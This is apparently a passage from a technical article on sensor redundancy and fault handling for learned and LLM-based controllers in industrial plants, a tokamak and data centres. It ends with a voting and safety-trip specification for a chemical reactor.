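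Adding a sensor can make a controller worse. A poor second sensor can cause false alarms without adding much useful information, and when two sensors disagree, their readings alone don't show which one is wrong. Bohez and colleagues tested a robot that performed better with two added lidars while they worked, but worse than random when they were missing.

Waymo and other developers that combine cameras, radar and lidar reply that these sensors have different weaknesses. Darkness and glare, for instance, affect cameras much more than radar. Removing the second sensor also leaves the first sensor's errors in place. If the cameras miss a stopped lorry, a car without radar has no conflicting radar reading to reveal the mistake.

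Experiments suggest that how a controller combines its sensors can greatly affect its performance. Liu and colleagues added mild noise to the sensors of their simulated racing car. A controller that combined all three types of sensor and was trained with sensor dropout lost 9.8 per cent of its score, while a system that switched between three single-sensor controllers lost 51.7 per cent. Both had the same sensors available, so the result supports combining them well but does not show that three types are better than one.

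Public crash figures for Tesla and Waymo cannot settle the question either, because their cars also differ in software, maps, human supervision and the roads they use. The argument is much weaker for the reactor, because its thermometers all measure the same temperature, and taking the median of three readings resolves any disagreement caused by a single fault.

### Learned controllers in service

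Google announced in 2018 that an AI system was directly controlling the cooling in several of its data centres. Every five minutes, the system read thousands of sensors, and neural networks predicted how different actions would affect energy use. The system discarded actions whose predicted effects were too uncertain, and the local control system checked the rest against safety limits. Operators could switch the AI off and return to ordinary automatic control.

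These checks protect well against a bad decision by the network but less well against a bad sensor, because a limit check that uses the same false temperature will allow the wrong action. Google did not explain in its announcement how the system would handle a reading that was plausible but wrong.

In their public accounts of Yokogawa's algorithm at the ENEOS chemical plant, the companies mainly describe the plant's performance and the safeguards (fixed limits, alarms, interlocks and operators). They say little about whether the algorithm's inputs have duplicate transmitters, or what it would do if one drifted.

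A recent fusion experiment is much better documented. In *Dynamic Plasma Shape Control with Arbitrary Sensor Subsets*, Sorokin, Stokolesov and colleagues (2026) trained a controller for DIII-D, a tokamak in San Diego. A tokamak uses magnetic fields to hold hot plasma in a ring, and the controller commands the magnets' power supplies to give the plasma the desired shape. It has directed two shape changes on the real machine.

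The network has 146 inputs: 71 magnetic probes, 43 loops that measure magnetic flux, 20 coil currents, the plasma current and 11 numbers describing the target shape. At the start of each simulated training run, the software replaced each probe or loop signal with its average value with a probability of 30 per cent. The network received no flag for missing signals. Before a real experiment, an inspection identifies the unavailable sensors, and the controller runs without them.

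Giving the network all the raw readings makes sense for this machine. The probes measure the magnetic field at different places, so engineers can't simply take their median, but the signals overlap enough for the controller to work without some of them. In simulation, the controller performed almost as well as one trained specifically for the sensors that were broken.

The protection against undetected faults is narrower. Replacing a missing signal with its average resembles a sensor stuck at that value, so the training covers that fault to some extent. It does not cover a large offset. Nor does it cover a sensor that fails partway through a run, because the same sensors were missing throughout each training run. Training also never removed the coil currents or the plasma current, so the controller could still depend heavily on any one of those 21 measurements.

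The reactor needs continuous checks and a fallback because it may run for months between inspections. Sorokin and colleagues count it as an advantage that their design needs no backup controller, but a tokamak experiment lasts seconds, and staff can inspect the sensors before the next one.

Layered control can provide part of that fallback if its layers do not all depend on the same unvoted thermometer. Bloor and colleagues describe a design in which a learned controller sets economic schedules and a conventional controller below it keeps the process within its limits.

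### Do language-model recovery agents check the readings?

*From Detection to Action* also proposes using language-model agents to help plants recover from faults. The agents suggest a new operating state or new setpoints, and a simulation tests each suggestion before the plant acts on it. Ordinary controllers still move the valves. If the agents do not find an acceptable plan in time, a safety system takes over.

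The agents largely treat the readings as true. Separate monitoring software detects faults and identifies them for the agents. The reactor tests included no sensor faults. The tests on a set of mixing tanks included one, but it was already labelled when the agents received it.

The correct response to that fault was to keep using the normal pumping route. GPT-4.1-mini succeeded in all ten runs and GPT-4o-mini in six, failing the others because it switched to the bypass unnecessarily. This tests whether an agent overreacts to a known sensor fault, and handling an unknown one would be harder.

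The simulation can also start from a false reading. In *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (Vyas, Gill and colleagues, 2026), the checking software copies the plant's state into a simulated plant and runs the proposed action there. If the invented reactor is at 95 °C but its thermometer is stuck at 75 °C, the simulated reactor will start at 75 °C, so a proposal to reduce the cooling may pass the check.

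The monitoring software checks some physical balances, which could reveal certain sensor faults, but the reactor tests did not try this. Speed would be less of a problem, since the average reactor run with GPT-4.1-mini took 52 seconds, in which the invented reactor would warm by 1.7 °C. A plant that uses such agents should give voted readings, with their validity flags, to both the agents and the simulation that checks them.

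### A specification for the reactor

The learned controller adjusts the coolant valve during normal running, and a PID loop handles start-up. The table lists the inputs. The earlier fault test, which had a pass mark of 100 °C, showed where one sensor is enough.

| Input | Arrangement | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Reactor temperature | Three thermometers, with the median going to the controller | One false reading took the reactor to 120 °C |
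| Check on the reactor temperature | Heat balance, calculated from the coolant flow and its two temperatures | Can reveal an error that all three thermometers share |
| Feed flow | One flowmeter | The worst fault tested led to 85 °C |
| Coolant outlet temperature | One thermometer | The worst fault tested led to 83 °C |
| Pressure | One gauge | The worst fault tested led to 81 °C |
| Coolant inlet temperature, coolant flow and tank level | One instrument each, if they pass the same test | The results table did not include them |

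The three reactor thermometers need separate pockets in the tank and separate input cards, and technicians should calibrate them at different times. All 14 temperature tags are derived from the median of their readings. The heat balance is not an input to the network, so that it can be used as an independent check on the temperature.

A fixed stop keeps the coolant flow at no less than half its normal rate, whatever the network commands. In the original example, halving the flow made the reactor warm by 2 °C a minute. Without the stop, the network could close the valve completely, and the reactor might heat too fast for the trip to work in time.

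Fixed logic, not the network, decides which of these states applies:

| State | Temperature used | What the controller may do |
|---|---|---|
| All three thermometers are valid and agree within 5 °C | Median | Move the coolant valve freely above the fixed stop |
| One thermometer is invalid, or differs from the median by more than 5 °C for a minute | Higher of the other two | Cut the coolant by no more than 10 per cent below normal, for up to 72 hours |
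| The median differs from the heat balance by more than 7 °C for a minute | Median, marked as suspect | Add coolant but not cut it below normal, while operators reduce the feed |
| Only two thermometers are in use and they disagree by more than 5 °C | None | Nothing; the logic closes the feed and sets a high coolant flow |
| Fewer than two thermometers are valid | None | Nothing; the logic closes the feed and sets a high coolant flow |
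| The network stops or sends an invalid command | Median | Nothing; a PID loop takes over the valve |

If more than one state applies, the logic uses the most restrictive one. The high coolant flow is a safe default only if engineers have ruled out a dangerous build-up of unreacted material. After a fault, the logic should increase cooling immediately but reduce it gradually, and restore full control only after a technician has confirmed the repair.

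If the thermometers read 80, 80 and 95 °C, as in the earlier alarm example, the logic compares the 95 with the heat balance before rejecting it. If the heat balance is closer to 95, the logic treats the temperature as unknown and closes the feed. Because the heat balance can be off by 6.3 °C, it can reliably show which reading is wrong only when the readings differ by more than about 12.6 °C. For smaller differences, the controller should use the highest reading until someone has checked.

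The trip has two thermometers of its own, and either can shut the reactor down at 110 °C. If 15 per cent of their failures have a shared cause, they contribute about 0.0007 to the trip's average probability of failure on demand (PFDavg). That leaves about 0.0013 of the 0.002 allowance for the logic and valves. A third thermometer with two-out-of-three (2oo3) voting would be worth adding if false trips are expensive.

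The trip does not use the controller's three thermometers because, as calculated earlier, shared faults could then cause runaways more often than the company tolerates. That calculation assumed that 5 per cent of failures have a shared cause. At 15 per cent, such faults would be three times as frequent. The trip should preferably also use a different type of thermometer, such as thermocouples if the controller uses resistance thermometers.
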